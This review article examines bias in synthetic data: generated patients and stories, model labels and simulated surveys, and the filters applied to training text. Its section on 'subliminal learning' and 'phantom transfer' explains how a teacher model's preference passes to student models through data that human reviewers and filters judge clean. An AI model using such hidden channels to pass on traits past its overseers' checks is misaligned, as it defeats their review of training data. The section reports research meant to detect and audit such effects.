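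Men make up about 61% of real heart attack patients but 93% of those GPT-4o generates. Exaggeration is a possible cause of this gap, but probably not the only one. Squaring the probabilities, as in the earlier examples of sharpening, would raise 61% only to 71%. Reaching 93% would require raising them to nearly the sixth power.

GPT-4o did somewhat better than GPT-4 overall. GPT-4 over-represented men in 14 of the 15 conditions, by 30 points on average. GPT-4o over-represented men in 11 conditions, by 19 points on average, and women in the other four, by 17 on average. Across all 15 conditions, GPT-4o's average excess of men is about 9 points, but this understates its bias because errors in opposite directions partly cancel out. The average size of its errors is about 18 points.

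Models exaggerate some differences between groups but not others. In *Plausible Patients, Impossible Populations* (Keough, 2026), four inexpensive models, including Gemini 3 Flash, completed questionnaires as invented psychiatric patients. On a depression scale from 0 to 24, Black American adults score 0.3 points higher than white American adults. Averaged over the four models, the simulated Black patients scored 0.1 points lower than the white ones, though results varied by model. The simulated gap between rich and poor patients was too large, at 4.8 points. The population gap is about 3.3 points when the poor group includes only people on Medicaid, as the poor invented patients were.

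Keough's results also show why reviewing cases one at a time misses this kind of bias. Among the simulated patients with high scores, 97% had a combination of symptoms that met a standard diagnostic rule, but 18% of all the simulated patients scored high enough to need treatment, compared with 7.5% of American adults.

### More women, in much the same order

In stories, models often err in the opposite direction and include too many women. In *More Women, Same Stereotypes*, Chen, Zhan and colleagues (2025) asked ten models, including GPT-4o, Gemini 2.0 Flash and several small open models, for the opening of a story about a person in a given occupation. They requested 75 stories from each model for each of 106 occupations and inferred the main character's gender from the name.

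Women were the main characters in roughly 65% to 80% of the stories, depending on the model. Women made up at least 80% of the characters in 35 occupations, while men did so in only five. Even lawyers were mostly women. The average share of men was 14 to 29 percentage points lower than in US labour statistics.

Chen and colleagues then ranked the occupations by their share of men and compared this ranking with one from the labour statistics and one from a 2003 study in which people rated how male or female each job seemed. They measured agreement with Kendall's tau, the share of pairs of occupations in the same order minus the share in the opposite order. For Gemini 2.0 Flash, tau was 0.54 with the labour statistics and 0.64 with the stereotype ratings, so roughly 77% and 82% of pairs were in the same order.

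All ten models' rankings were closer to the stereotype ratings than to the labour statistics, but the differences in tau were small, between 0.03 and 0.12. Part of the difference may arise because the labour statistics combine some jobs that the ratings keep apart, such as writer and author, which makes their ranking coarser. It is therefore more certain that the old ranking largely persisted than that it matches stereotypes better than the actual workforce.

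A representation gap can shrink while a stereotype stays the same, as in this invented example. The figures are the percentage of women in each occupation.

| | Workforce | Human stories | Generated stories |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nurses | 80 | 80 | 95 |
| Lawyers | 40 | 20 | 35 |
| Engineers | 15 | 5 | 20 |
| Average | 45 | 35 | 50 |
| Nurses minus engineers | 65 | 75 | 75 |

In every occupation, the share of women is 15 points higher in the generated stories than in the human stories. This halves the average difference from the workforce, from 10 points to 5. But the share of women is still 75 points higher among nurses than among engineers, a gap 10 points wider than in the workforce. A model trained on either set of stories could learn to associate nurses with women and engineers with men. If the generator added another 15 points to lawyers and engineers, women would be over-represented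 by 15 points on average, and the occupations would still rank in the same order by share of women.

### Where over-correction comes from

Chen and colleagues suggest that post-training caused the excess of women. They cite GPT-2 XL, which predates heavy tuning on human feedback: 82% of the main characters in its output were men. That fits their explanation, but GPT-2 XL is also much smaller than the newer models and was trained on different text.

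GPT-4o didn't overrepresent women in every setting. Chen and colleagues and Krieger and colleagues both tested the model, and its share of men was 19 percentage points too low in stories about jobs but 32 points too high among heart-attack patients. Gender and occupation is one of the best-known tests of bias in language models, so developers may have trained models to avoid that bias without considering heart patients.

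A prompt can also cause over-correction. When Zack and colleagues asked GPT-4 to avoid bias, it described too many women and Black patients for every disease, regardless of who actually gets it. Asking it to consider the real distribution changed little. Nagesh and colleagues' fairness prompt similarly produced a far larger share of Black patients than in the real records.

All the models in these studies came out in 2025 or earlier, so the exact figures may not hold for current ones.

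### Which measures favour which text

Generated text has weaker caste associations than human text and, less certainly, weaker religious ones, at least when a model turns Hindi web text into textbooks. Human text does better in news articles, but that comparison used human text as the standard. In photo captions, GPT-4 and crowd workers show similar gender stereotypes, but GPT-4's are more repetitive, which slightly favours the crowd workers.

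Generated text compares poorly with population figures, but that doesn't show that human text is better, because none of the studies of patients or fictional workers counted the people in similar texts that people wrote. Zack and colleagues note that existing medical teaching materials are biased too. A professor who wants students to remember sarcoidosis may also choose a Black woman as the example nearly every time. To find out, someone would have to count the patients in the cases medical schools already use.

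## When models supply labels, ratings and survey answers

When a model only labels text that people wrote, any bias it adds is in the labels. Developers use models to flag hateful posts, score essays and pick the better of two answers, then train other models on the results. Whether this reduces bias depends partly on whose judgments the model replaces, because people's judgments vary a lot.

### The same tweet, different annotators

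Sap, Card and colleagues (2019), in *The Risk of Racial Bias in Hate Speech Detection*, found that tweets with features of African American English tended to have higher toxicity ratings in several widely used datasets. They also found that classifiers trained on these datasets learned the pattern and were up to twice as likely to label tweets as offensive if they were in this dialect or came from self-identified African Americans.

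That correlation alone doesn't show that the annotators were biased, since the tweets might have differed in other ways. But according to *Harm Is Behavioural, Moderation Is Lexical* (2026), a review, annotators were significantly less likely to call a tweet offensive when told its likely dialect. The review also describes a 2022 study in which annotators with higher scores on a scale of racist beliefs rated African American English as more toxic and anti-Black language as less toxic. A dataset's bias can therefore change when different people label the same text.

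Models have a similar bias. In *Large Language Models Reproduce Racial Stereotypes When Used for Text Annotation* (2026), all 19 models rated texts in African American English as less professional in tone and their writers as less educated. Eighteen of them also rated the texts as more toxic. The average gap was 0.77 for professional tone, 0.31 for how hireable the writer seemed, and 0.09 for toxicity. The same model might therefore do less harm when it labels toxic posts than when it screens job applications.

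Developers also use reward models to score answers in place of human raters during post-training. Mire, Aysola and colleagues (2025) found in *Rejected Dialects* that reward models matched human preferences 4% less accurately on average for texts in African American English than for texts in mainstream English.

### People and the models that imitate them

Giorgi, Cima and colleagues (2025), in *Human and LLM Biases in Hate Speech Annotations*, studied how labels vary with the annotator's identity and the target's. They used 135,556 labels that 8,472 crowd workers gave to posts from Twitter, Reddit and YouTube. Each label was "hate", "not hate" or "maybe".

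The researchers compared each group of annotators with everyone else who had labelled the same posts. Let *O* be the number of comparisons in which the group's label was more severe, *U* the number in which it was less severe, and *A* the number in which the labels matched. Two measures then describe the group's bias:

intensity = (*O* − *U*) / (*O* + *U*)

prevalence = (*O* + *U*) / (*O* + *U* + *A*)

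Suppose older annotators' labels match other people's in 140 of 200 comparisons, are more severe in 45 and less severe in 15. The prevalence is 60/200 = 0.3, and the intensity is (45 − 15)/60 = 0.5. If the 60 disagreements were split evenly, the prevalence would still be 0.3, but the intensity would be 0 because neither group would be consistently stricter.

Giorgi and colleagues tested 1,950 combinations of annotator group and target group, such as atheists labelling posts about blind people. They found significant differences, most of them mild, in 900 combinations (46%). Teenagers and young adults generally saw less hate than other annotators, while middle-aged and older people saw more.

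They then had Solar, an open model with about 10 billion parameters, label the same posts while imitating each annotator. Each prompt listed characteristics such as the annotator's age, race, religion, income and political views. Only 65 of the 1,950 combinations, or 3.3%, showed significant differences in the model's labels. The number of labels can't explain the drop, because the model produced one for every human label.

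The model's remaining biases mostly didn't resemble those of the people it was imitating. Both the people and the model had a significant bias in 36 combinations, but the correlation between the intensities of their biases was −0.1, close to no relationship. When imitating Christians, for example, Solar often labelled hate against bisexual people less severely than it did under other personas. One bias did match, with both real and simulated men giving more severe labels to posts about gay people.

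These measures only detect differences between groups of annotators, so they don't show that the model was less biased than the human annotators. A model that ignored the persona and labelled every post in African American English hateful would have a prevalence of zero, because its labels would never differ between personas. Solar largely ignored the personas. On posts that had divided the human annotators, its labels with and without a persona had an agreement score of 0.72, where 1 is perfect agreement. The three other models tested were even less responsive. All four were small, and larger models might imitate people better.

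Some of the differences between people's labels may also be worth keeping. Giorgi and colleagues point out that there is no correct label for comparison, and that people who see more hate against their own group may notice something others miss. Replacing their differing labels with a single label from a model would remove any such insight along with any prejudice.

### Losing the minority's opinion

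*Under the Surface* (Das, de Langis and colleagues, 2024) compared model labels with individual human labels for sentiment, offensive language, hate speech and moral judgments. The five models tested, including ChatGPT and Llama 2, are now several generations old. On the sentiment data, ChatGPT matched the majority's label most often and the minority's label least often.

ChatGPT's answers also varied less than people's. The researchers tried to simulate several annotators by running each model with five different sampling settings. For a post suggesting that people linked to a synagogue are usually the ones who vandalize it, one of the three human annotators disagreed with the other two, while all five ChatGPT labels matched the majority. For a post about the Pope and Muslims, all five matched the one annotator who disagreed with the other two.

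Some of this is unsurprising, since the labels come from five runs of one model rather than five people with different lives. The loss still matters if a developer trains a model on the labels. When Das and colleagues trained a classifier on the model labels, common labels became even more dominant in its output, which sometimes left out minority opinions entirely. This is bias amplification, but classifiers often favour common labels whoever provides them, so the model labels may be only part of the cause.

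### What agreement with people can't show

Many studies judge model labels by how often they match the label that most human annotators chose. This is a reasonable way to test whether a model can replace the annotators, but not whether it is less biased than they are, because a model scored against any human reference standard can at best equal the people who set that standard.

Suppose speakers of a dialect find 10 of 100 posts written in it offensive. Most of the annotators don't speak the dialect, and the majority flags those 10 plus 20 harmless ones.

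| Who labels the posts | Offensive posts flagged | Harmless posts flagged | Agreement with the majority |
|---|---|---|---|
| Human majority | 10 of 10 | 20 of 90 | 100% |
| Model A | 10 of 10 | 5 of 90 | 85% |
| Model B | 10 of 10 | 35 of 90 | 85% |

A model's agreement score doesn't show whether the model corrects people's mistakes or adds new ones. Model A removes most of the annotators' bias and model B makes it much worse, but they have the same score because each differs from the majority on 15 posts. A third model that copied the majority would score 100% and reproduce all of the majority's bias.

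Adding annotators doesn't help if most of them make the same mistake, and the choice of annotators also matters. *Wisdom of the LLM Crowd* (Wang, Khatiwada and colleagues, 2026) had six models and 34 crowd workers label posts about the 2024 US election for hate speech, conspiracy claims and other harmful content. Measured against the human labels, the models found 68% of the satirical posts and 90% of the speculative ones, with the other categories in between. These scores might be different with another group of workers. Of the 34, 24 were men and only two were under 35, and the paper also examines how politics and other characteristics shape people's labels.

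Agreement among models is no better as evidence. In the same study, the best combinations of models agreed with each other more than the crowd workers did, with scores of 0.70 and 0.62 on a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect agreement. But models that learned from similar text may make the same errors. In *Biased by Design?*, by Voutsa, Tsapatsoulis and Djouvas (2025), three versions of ChatGPT agreed strongly with each other about hotel reviews but less with a human expert, partly because they often chose "neutral" for unclear cases. Because the study used only one expert, it is hard to know who was right about those reviews.

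### When there is a correct answer

To compare people and models fairly, researchers need a correct answer that doesn't come from either. Petter Törnberg, a social scientist at the University of Amsterdam, used politicians' party membership. He collected 500 tweets that US senators had posted shortly before the 2020 election, half by Democrats and half by Republicans. GPT-4, crowd workers and political scientists guessed each senator's party from a single tweet.

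Törnberg (2024), in *Large Language Models Outperform Expert Coders and Supervised Classifiers*, reports these results:

| Who guessed | Correct guesses |
|---|---|
| GPT-4 | 93.4% |
| Experts, on average | 83.0% |
| Experts, by majority vote | 86.0% |
| Crowd workers, on average | 80.4% |
| Crowd workers, by most common answer | 85.4% |

If Törnberg had used the experts' majority vote as the correct answers, many of GPT-4's correct answers would have counted as errors. For example, one tweet celebrated Down Syndrome Awareness Month. Two of the three experts and eight of the ten crowd workers guessed that a Democrat had written it, but GPT-4 correctly chose Republican. When asked for its reasons, GPT-4 mentioned opposition to abortion, though such explanations don't necessarily reveal how a model reached its answer.

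The bias results are less impressive than the accuracy figures. An earlier version of the study, *ChatGPT-4 Outperforms Experts and Crowd Workers in Annotating Political Twitter Messages* (Törnberg, 2023), found that GPT-4, experts and crowd workers all guessed "Democrat" too often. GPT-4's bias did not differ significantly from the experts', but the crowd workers' was significantly larger. Replacing crowd workers with GPT-4 would therefore have reduced this bias, but replacing experts probably would not have.

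GPT-4 may have seen some of these public tweets, along with their authors' names, during training. Törnberg partly addressed this by also testing randomly selected users, to check that the model did similarly well when the answer was not public. He also tested tweets from ten other countries. GPT-4 was more accurate than two conventional classifiers in each country, but he compared it with people only for the US.

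Generalisations about groups also help with this task. GPT-4 correctly guessed that a Republican had posted a Bible verse, and said that Republicans are more likely to emphasise religion in public. That association is useful for guessing someone's party, but could be harmful when judging whether a religious person's post is hateful. Törnberg's result is therefore good evidence that a model's knowledge can reduce errors in labels, but weak evidence about social bias.

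*Large language models as a substitute for human experts* (2025) extends the comparison to news articles and four different variables. It compares GPT-4's labels with those of human experts, without party membership as an independent check on which labels are right.

### A test of bias that a model helped to write

*GPT is Not an Annotator* (Felkner, Thompson and May, 2024) provides the main evidence against using model labels for sensitive topics. To test language models for antisemitism, the researchers surveyed 203 Jewish people about stereotypes they had encountered. Human experts read the written answers and extracted short phrases, such as "are greedy". The researchers inserted these into pairs of sentences, such as "All Jews are greedy" and "All Christians are greedy", and checked which sentence a language model assigned a higher probability.

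Reading descriptions of hatred for hours is distressing, especially for members of the targeted group. The researchers therefore tested whether GPT-3.5-Turbo could extract the phrases from this survey and an earlier one of LGBTQ+ people. They told it how many phrases the experts had found, which made the task easier than it would be in practice.

Fewer than half of the model's phrases were usable without changes. Nearly 20% of the phrases from the Jewish survey and over 30% of those from the LGBTQ+ survey expressed stereotypes that weren't in the respondent's answer. The model often replaced what respondents had written with the same few familiar stereotypes, such as "are manipulative" for Jewish people and "are promiscuous" for LGBTQ+ people.

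The model also sometimes swapped victims and perpetrators. Several lesbian respondents described men catcalling them, but the model produced the stereotype "Lesbians catcall others". About 29% of its phrases for lesbians reversed the meaning of the original answer.

These errors changed the results of the bias test. Felkner and colleagues scored 20 language models on both the human and the GPT versions of the test. For antisemitism, the scores from one version explained 73% of the variation in the scores from the other. For anti-LGBTQ+ bias, they explained only 14%. A developer who relied on the GPT version could therefore easily choose the wrong model as the least biased.

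Using people's work as the standard is easier to defend here than in the hate-speech studies, because anyone can check whether a phrase appears in a respondent's answer, and a phrase that reverses the answer is wrong even if every annotator accepts it. But the study tested only GPT-3.5-Turbo, which is several generations old. Newer models would probably make far fewer errors when summarising a short answer, so the error rates are mainly of historical interest, though a developer could repeat the check with a current model.

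### Stricter scores or unequal treatment?

A model can also give lower scores than people without treating any group unfairly. In *Cyborg Data*, North and Ormerod (2025) studied this using essays by American school students, which human raters had scored from 1 to 6. They trained the 8-billion-parameter Llama 3.1 on some of the human scores, had it score the remaining essays, and combined the human and model scores into one training set.

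The combined scores were lower than the human scores for nearly every group. North and Ormerod conclude that this negative bias is stronger for groups with historically lower grades, such as English learners and students with disabilities. The average scores only weakly support that conclusion. The table shows how much each average changed when the model supplied 90% or 80% of the scores.

| Students | Human average | Change with 90% model scores | Change with 80% model scores |
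|---|---|---|---|
| Native English speakers | 3.40 | −0.07 | −0.08 |
| English learners | 2.72 | +0.03 | −0.09 |
| No disability | 3.48 | −0.09 | −0.08 |
| With a disability | 2.84 | −0.02 | −0.10 |
| Not economically disadvantaged | 3.69 | −0.11 | −0.07 |
| Economically disadvantaged | 3.05 | −0.06 | −0.09 |
| White | 3.45 | −0.08 | −0.07 |
| Black | 3.16 | −0.05 | −0.10 |
| American Indian or Alaskan Native | 3.18 | −0.19 | −0.22 |

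When the model supplied 90% of the scores, the disadvantaged groups in the first three pairs lost less than the others, and English learners gained slightly. When it supplied 80%, the disadvantaged groups lost slightly more than the others. These differences are small and change direction between mixtures, so they look more like the effect of general strictness than of unequal treatment.

American Indian and Alaskan Native students are a possible exception, since their average fell about twice as much as most other groups' averages. But the training set contained only 68 of their essays, so their average would fall by 0.19 if 13 essays each lost one point. The larger fall appears in several of the mixtures, but these all contain the same 68 essays, so they don't independently confirm it.

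A simple model separates strictness from unequal treatment:

average score = *b* + *s* × model + *g* × group + *u* × model × group

"Model" is 1 for the set with model scores and 0 for the set with human scores, and "group" is 1 for the students in question and 0 for the comparison group. The number *s* measures how much stricter or more lenient the model is overall, and *u* measures any extra change for the group. For English learners, *u* is +0.10 when 90% of the scores come from the model and −0.01 when 80% do.

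*Towards Understanding Bias in Synthetic Data for Evaluation* (Rahmani, Ramineni and colleagues, 2025) separated GPT-4's general leniency in judging search results from any preference for search systems that used GPT models. On one measure of search quality, GPT-4's judgments raised scores by an estimated 0.069 compared with human judgments, and by a further 0.032 for GPT-based systems. On another measure, the general increase was 0.207, and the extra 0.018 for GPT-based systems could have been due to chance. Most of the bias was therefore general leniency, and any preference for GPT-based systems was small.

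Even a clear value of *u* wouldn't show whether the human raters or the model was biased in the essay study. A positive *u* could be a correction if the raters had been too harsh on English learners, but it would be an error if they had been fair. Researchers could investigate by having the raters and the model score two versions of the same essay, with the same argument but different amounts of non-native grammar. The rubric would still have to specify how much grammar should count.

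General strictness is easier to fix than unequal treatment, because a developer can raise all the scores by the same amount. But if nobody corrects it and students need a 4 to enter an advanced course, a uniform reduction will exclude more people from whichever group has more students just above that mark. The model also gave fewer top scores. The share of sixes was 2.3% with 90% model scores and 3.5% with 10%, which may explain why some higher-scoring groups lost more in the 90% mixture.

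### Simulated survey answers

In a simulated survey, the model invents the answers a person might give. The prompt describes that person, for example a 45-year-old Republican woman from Ohio. Bisbee, Clinton and colleagues (2024) tested this in *Synthetic Replacements for Human Survey Data?* They asked ChatGPT to adopt different personas and rate 11 social and political groups, then compared its ratings with people's answers in the American National Election Study, a long-running survey of US voters.

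ChatGPT's average ratings were close to those in the real survey, but its answers varied less than people's. The relationships between respondents' characteristics and their ratings also often differed from those in the survey. Small changes to the prompt's wording altered the answers, and the same prompt produced different answers over a three-month period.

When a model's answers vary less than people's, groups can look more different than they are. Suppose that Democrats rate a labour union at 70 out of 100 on average and Republicans at 50, with a standard deviation of 20 in both groups. If the ratings follow a bell curve, about 16% of Republicans like the union more than the average Democrat does. Now suppose that a model gets both averages right but produces a standard deviation of 5. Almost no simulated Republican will rate the union above 70. The averages are still 20 points apart,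 but party now appears to determine almost completely what people think of the union.

Wang, Morgenstern and Dickerson (2025), in *Large language models that replace human participants can harmfully misportray and flatten identity groups*, compared answers from four models with those of 3,200 human participants across 16 demographic identities. The models' answers varied less than those of real group members, which the researchers call flattening. The answers could also be closer to what outsiders imagine a group thinks than to what its members say. One likely reason is that web text about a group often does not show whether the author belongs to it.

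More detailed prompts may not solve this. Santurkar and colleagues (2023), as cited in Giorgi and colleagues' review of earlier work, found that models' opinions differed substantially from those of many demographic groups, even when the prompt steered the models towards a particular group. But these models are now old, and newer ones may imitate people better.

Asking a model for one answer per persona probably makes flattening worse, because the model may choose the most typical answer each time. Researchers could instead ask the model what share of a group would give each answer and draw the simulated responses from those shares, a method similar to the one that improved the records of Californians. This could restore some of the missing variation, but the shares would still be wrong if the model had learned about the group mainly from outsiders.

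## What human review and filtering remove, miss and add

Developers usually have people or programs review and filter data before training a model on them, whether a person or a generator produced the data. This review can reduce a bias, leave it unchanged or create a new one.

Suppose that 10% of a country's nurses are men, and that a language model writes 1,000 short biographies of nurses, only 50 of them about men. A reviewer reads the biographies one at a time and rejects any that contain errors or insults. The reviewer correctly accepts "Maria has worked on the children's ward for twelve years" because nothing is wrong with it. If the reviewer rejects one in ten of the biographies of men and one in ten of those of women, 900 remain and 45 of them are about men, so the men's share is still 5%.

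More generally, if *p* is the men's share before the review, and the reviewer keeps a fraction *m* of the biographies of men and *w* of those of women, the share afterwards is

*pm* / (*pm* + (1 − *p*)*w*).

This differs from *p* only if *m* and *w* differ. To reach 10% by rejection alone, the reviewer would have to discard 500 of the 950 biographies of women, even though none of them has a fault that would justify discarding it.

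An auditor can check the whole set by counting within a random sample. A sample of 400 biographies would give the men's share to within about two percentage points, even if the full set contained millions. But the auditor has to decide beforehand what to count and which reference standard to use, and counting misses some faults that a reader would notice. For example, a biography that calls the same man "he" and then "she" would barely change the totals.

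### Biographies balanced by design

An early project combined both kinds of control. Yuan, Callison-Burch and colleagues (2021), in *SynthBio*, set out to improve on WikiBio, a test set that pairs lists of facts about real people with the openings of their Wikipedia articles. WikiBio contains far more men than women. The researchers replaced the real people with invented ones, in four steps:

1. A program chose each person's occupation, nationality, birth date and gender. It picked male, female or non-binary with equal probability. A language model with 137 billion parameters then filled in the other facts, such as name and education.
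2. Human raters checked the lists, edited 44% of them and discarded 2%.
3. The model wrote three biographies from each list.
4. Raters revised the biographies so that they matched the lists, and discarded 43% as beyond repair.

The table shows which pronouns the biographies mainly used.

| Biographies | "He" | "She" | "They" | No majority |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| WikiBio test set | 59% | 12% | 2% | 27% |
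| SynthBio before the raters' revision | 45% | 40% | 9% | 6% |
| SynthBio, final version | 38% | 37% | 23% | 2% |

The numbers of men and women were nearly equal because the program assigned gender at random, not because of anything the model had learned. The model followed these assignments well for men and women but often failed to use "they" for non-binary people.

The raters read one biography at a time, yet the share that used "they" more than doubled. Discarding biographies can't explain all of this, because the number that used mainly "they" rose from about 750 to about 1,080 during the revision, while the total fell by almost half. The raters must have rewritten the pronouns in a few hundred. They could spot a wrong pronoun in a single biography because each list stated the person's gender. The nurses' biographies had no such lists. Felkner and colleagues' experts could likewise catch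 reversed stereotypes because they could compare each one with the respondent's answer.

Even so, the raters missed many of these errors. Yuan and colleagues had specifically told them to correct pronouns, but the final biographies often switched between "they" and "she" or "he", especially for non-binary people.

Other skews did not contradict any entry in the lists. Western institutions and awards appeared too often, and one Korean man had served in the US military, which could be true of an individual. Yuan and colleagues also note that 5.1% of the invented people had a PhD, compared with 2% of the US population. That is weaker evidence of skew, because the program had made a quarter of them scientists or theologians.

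### Correcting labels and removing texts

Review can also make it safer to ask a generator for unusual text. In *Increasing Diversity While Maintaining Accuracy*, Chung, Kamar and Amershi (2023) used GPT-3 to write training data for eight classification tasks, such as telling positive film reviews from negative ones. They raised the temperature from 0.3 to 1.3 and lowered the probability of words that GPT-3 had already used often. Both methods made the texts more varied, but fewer of them fitted their labels. For example, a request for a positive review might produce a lukewarm one.

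The researchers then tested two repairs. Replacing the wrong labels raised the accuracy of classifiers trained on the most varied data by 14.4 percentage points. Using both methods for variety improved accuracy over using neither by 9.4 points without this repair and by 17.8 points with it. Removing texts that didn't belong to the task, such as something other than a film review, produced no consistent gain. Chung and colleagues suggest that the removal may also have discarded borderline examples that were useful to the classifier.

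These figures probably overstate what human reviewers would achieve. A program corrected the labels, and in most tasks it was a classifier trained on the original human-labelled data. Unlike a person's, its accuracy couldn't fall through fatigue. It also applied much the same standard as the test, so copying any bias of the original annotators would have raised its scores. The study didn't measure social bias, but it suggests that correcting labels can offset one cost of making generated data less concentrated. The reviewers of WANLI also did more through labels than through rewriting.

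### Filters that remove some groups more than others

A review adds a representation gap when it keeps one group's texts more often than another's. The best-documented cases come from filters applied to web text written by people.

C4 is a collection of 365 million web pages that developers have used to train several language models. Its makers discarded every page containing any word from a list of sexual and offensive terms. *Documenting Large Webtext Corpora* (Dodge, Sap and colleagues, 2021) compared C4 with a version made without the list, using a classifier to guess each page's dialect. The list had removed 42% of the pages classified as African American English and 32% of those classified as Hispanic-aligned English, but only 6.2% of those classified as White-aligned English.

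Pages that mentioned a sexual orientation were more likely to be removed than pages that mentioned a race or ethnicity. Only 31% of the removed pages belonged to clusters that were largely about sex, and others were about medicine, law or politics. But some removals were correct. Dodge and colleagues read a sample of removed pages containing "lesbian" or "gay", and judged only 22% of the "lesbian" pages and 36% of the "gay" pages to be non-sexual or inoffensive.

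The 42% figure also depends on an unreliable classifier. For *Data Caricatures* (Deas, Vente and colleagues, 2025), three native speakers of African American Language read C4 texts that the same classifier had selected. They found features of the dialect in 45% of the texts it rated 50% to 60% likely to be African American Language, but in only 23% of those it rated above 90%. Many of the rest were lists of search terms or musicians' names. Deas and colleagues also found that texts classified as African American Language made up 0.11% of the collection without the word-list filter and 0.07% with it. The filter made the dialect's underrepresentation worse, but most of the underrepresentation existed before filtering.

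Newer filters often have the same tendency. Deas and colleagues tested 16 programs that judge language, toxicity or quality, and 13 were more likely to remove African American Language than White Mainstream English.

The direction can change with the filter, though. In *What Are They Filtering Out?*, Stranisci and Hardmeier (2025) applied seven filters to web text that mentioned well-known people. The table gives results for people from Western countries. The last column is calculated from the removal rates and the original numbers of mentions.

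| Filter | Mentions of men removed | Mentions of women removed | Women's share of what remains |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0% | 0% | 20.6% |
| List of sexual words | 2.3% | 4.2% | 20.3% |
| Toxicity classifier used for the Dolma corpus | 0.3% | 0.9% | 20.5% |
| Similarity to Wikipedia | 15.1% | 12.7% | 21.1% |
| Similarity to pages popular on Reddit | 44.6% | 33.1% | 23.9% |

The word list removed mentions of women almost twice as often as mentions of men, but it removed so little that the women's share barely changed. A ratio of removal rates can therefore make a filter look more damaging than it is, at least for the population as a whole. The quality filters in the last two rows had a larger effect and raised the women's share.

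It can also hide a change in how the remaining text portrays a group. Among Western women, the occupation that the filters for harmful text most often removed was pornographic actor, which was not among the most common occupations before filtering. Removing these women leaves fewer women in the data, but may also weaken an association between women and pornography.

Filters can treat groups differently even without a list of rude words. In *AboutMe*, Lucy, Gururangan and colleagues (2024) used the "about" pages of 10.3 million websites to find out whose text ten filters removed. One filter applied simple rules about length, repetition and symbols. It removed 42% of the pages from jewelry designers' sites but only 16% of those from counsellors' sites, probably because designers' pages often contain pictures and product names instead of sentences. Its removal rates varied less by region, from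 26% for Northern Europe to 31% for Eastern Asia. A quality filter can also introduce an artifact. *Removing Noise, not Finding Gold* (2025) describes a classifier that learned to treat short texts as good because its examples of good text happened to be short.

Human reviewers might keep much of what filters discard. In *Epistemic Injustice in Language Models* (Stranisci, Pranav and colleagues, 2026), two annotators read 500 web sentences and would have kept 88.5% of those the filters flagged. The researchers had chosen many sentences on which automatic systems disagreed, so the figure for ordinary flagged text may be lower. They also found that a list of sexual words flagged 77% of the sentences that mentioned transgender people and 49% of those that mentioned cisgender people. All of these sentences had triggered at least one filter, so these are not the rates for web text in general.

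None of these audits measured what the filters do to generated data. The effect could be smaller than on human text, because a generator that rarely writes slang or dialect leaves less for a filter to remove. But a generator may write this way partly because it was trained on filtered text. The human web data that researchers compare with generated data have often been through the same filters, so filtering can make both less varied.

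### A trait hidden in lists of numbers

Human review can fail even when someone reads every item carefully. Cloud, Le and colleagues reported in 2025 that a model can pick up another model's preference from seemingly unrelated data, an effect they called subliminal learning. In *Regularization Amplifies Subliminal Learning* (2026), Feng, Springer and colleagues repeated the experiment with Qwen2.5-7B, an open model. They prompted a "teacher" copy with the statement that it loved cats and asked it to continue sequences of numbers. They filtered out every answer that contained anything but numbers in the requested format, then trained a "student" copy, which never received the prompt about cats, on the remaining sequences.

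One student model was trained on 25,800 sequences using low-rank adaptation, which trains only a very small add-on to the model. It then named the cat as its favourite animal 87% of the time. A student model that had all of its weights adjusted on the same data named the cat only 3% of the time.

Nief, Fu and colleagues (2026) concluded in *Subliminal Learning is a LoRA Artifact* that the effect depends on low-rank adaptation and disappears when all the weights are trained. Feng and colleagues later found strong transfer when training all the weights with 500,000 sequences, so low-rank adaptation is not necessary, although it makes the effect much easier to produce. Nief and colleagues' other main finding still suggests that the effect is fragile. In one test, a student named the wolf in 50% of its answers under the system prompt used in training, but in only 13% with no system prompt, close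 to the 9% before training.

The effect is strongest when teacher and student start from the same base model. Feng and colleagues trained two students on the same million number sequences from a Qwen model prompted to prefer cats. The Qwen student named the cat in 57% to 80% of its answers, depending on the settings. The other student, based on Llama, a different family of models, did so in a few per cent, up from none in 1,000 answers before training. Researchers still disagree about the mechanism. One proposal is that imitating the numbers pushes the student towards the internal state that the prompt created in the teacher, which would work best in a model with the same internal structure.

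For ordinary language, using a different base model protects less, but careful reading helps more. In a variant called phantom transfer, the teacher answers everyday requests, and a filter removes any answer that refers to the teacher's preferred subject, such as Catholicism. The preference still passes to students, even those from other model families. Feng and colleagues found that about one answer in 200 contained words such as "grace" or "reverence", which hint at Catholicism without naming it. They then regenerated the answers and filtered them with a different, stricter language model, Gemini 3.5 Flash. Students trained on this version named Catholicism about half as often, so the stricter filter removed only part of the signal.

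Most of these experiments concern simple preferences, so they don't show that social bias spreads in the same way. Feng and colleagues came close to showing this when they repeated a test in which the teacher answered in French whenever a question contained a woman's name. Some students learned this habit from number sequences alone, but they had access to the teacher's probabilities for every next token, which reveal more than the numbers themselves.

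Human-written data can also pass on a model's preference if the model chooses which of them to keep. In another experiment, Feng and colleagues took pairs of better and worse answers, some of them from the question-and-answer site Stack Exchange. They kept the pairs in which a prompt about loving owls most increased a model's preference for the better answer. Student models trained on these pairs could acquire the preference for owls, depending on the training settings. The selection was deliberate, and an ordinary quality filter might have no such effect. But a reviewer who read the Stack Exchange pairs would find only human-written answers, with little or no trace of the preference for owls.

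An auditor can look for such effects by training a trial model on the data and questioning it. Feng and colleagues advise considering how the data will be used, because the same data can have almost no effect with one training method and a strong effect with another. The trial also needs a comparison. In *Tracing Subliminal Learning Through Pretraining* (2026), the researchers trained one student model on numbers from an altered model and another on numbers from an unaltered model, then measured how much more often the first student showed the trait. This method would detect only traits the auditor tests for, so a fondness for cats would be missed unless the auditor asked about animals.

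## What models learn from generated data

Training on a politically balanced dataset can make a model less balanced, so an audit of the dataset's proportions can miss the problem. Wang, Wu and colleagues (2024), in *Bias Amplification*, trained GPT-2 on 1,518 political news articles by human journalists, with equal numbers from left-leaning, centrist and right-leaning American outlets. According to a classifier, 46.8% of the articles GPT-2 generated were right-leaning before this training and 53.7% afterwards.

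### Why a model's bias can differ from its data's

Training a pretrained model on new data adjusts its existing associations instead of replacing them. Only about 5% of GPT-2's articles were left-leaning before it was trained on the 506 left-leaning examples, so those examples had to counteract a strong existing tendency.

The way a model chooses its answers can also exaggerate a pattern. Suppose a dataset contains short biographies that mention a hospital but no job title. Of the women, 70% are nurses and 30% are doctors, while 40% of the men are nurses and 60% are doctors. A classifier that always picks the more likely profession will label every woman a nurse and every man a doctor, so a difference of 30 percentage points in the data becomes 100 in the predictions. A classifier that instead picked professions at random according to those percentages would keep the difference at 30 points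 but make more mistakes.

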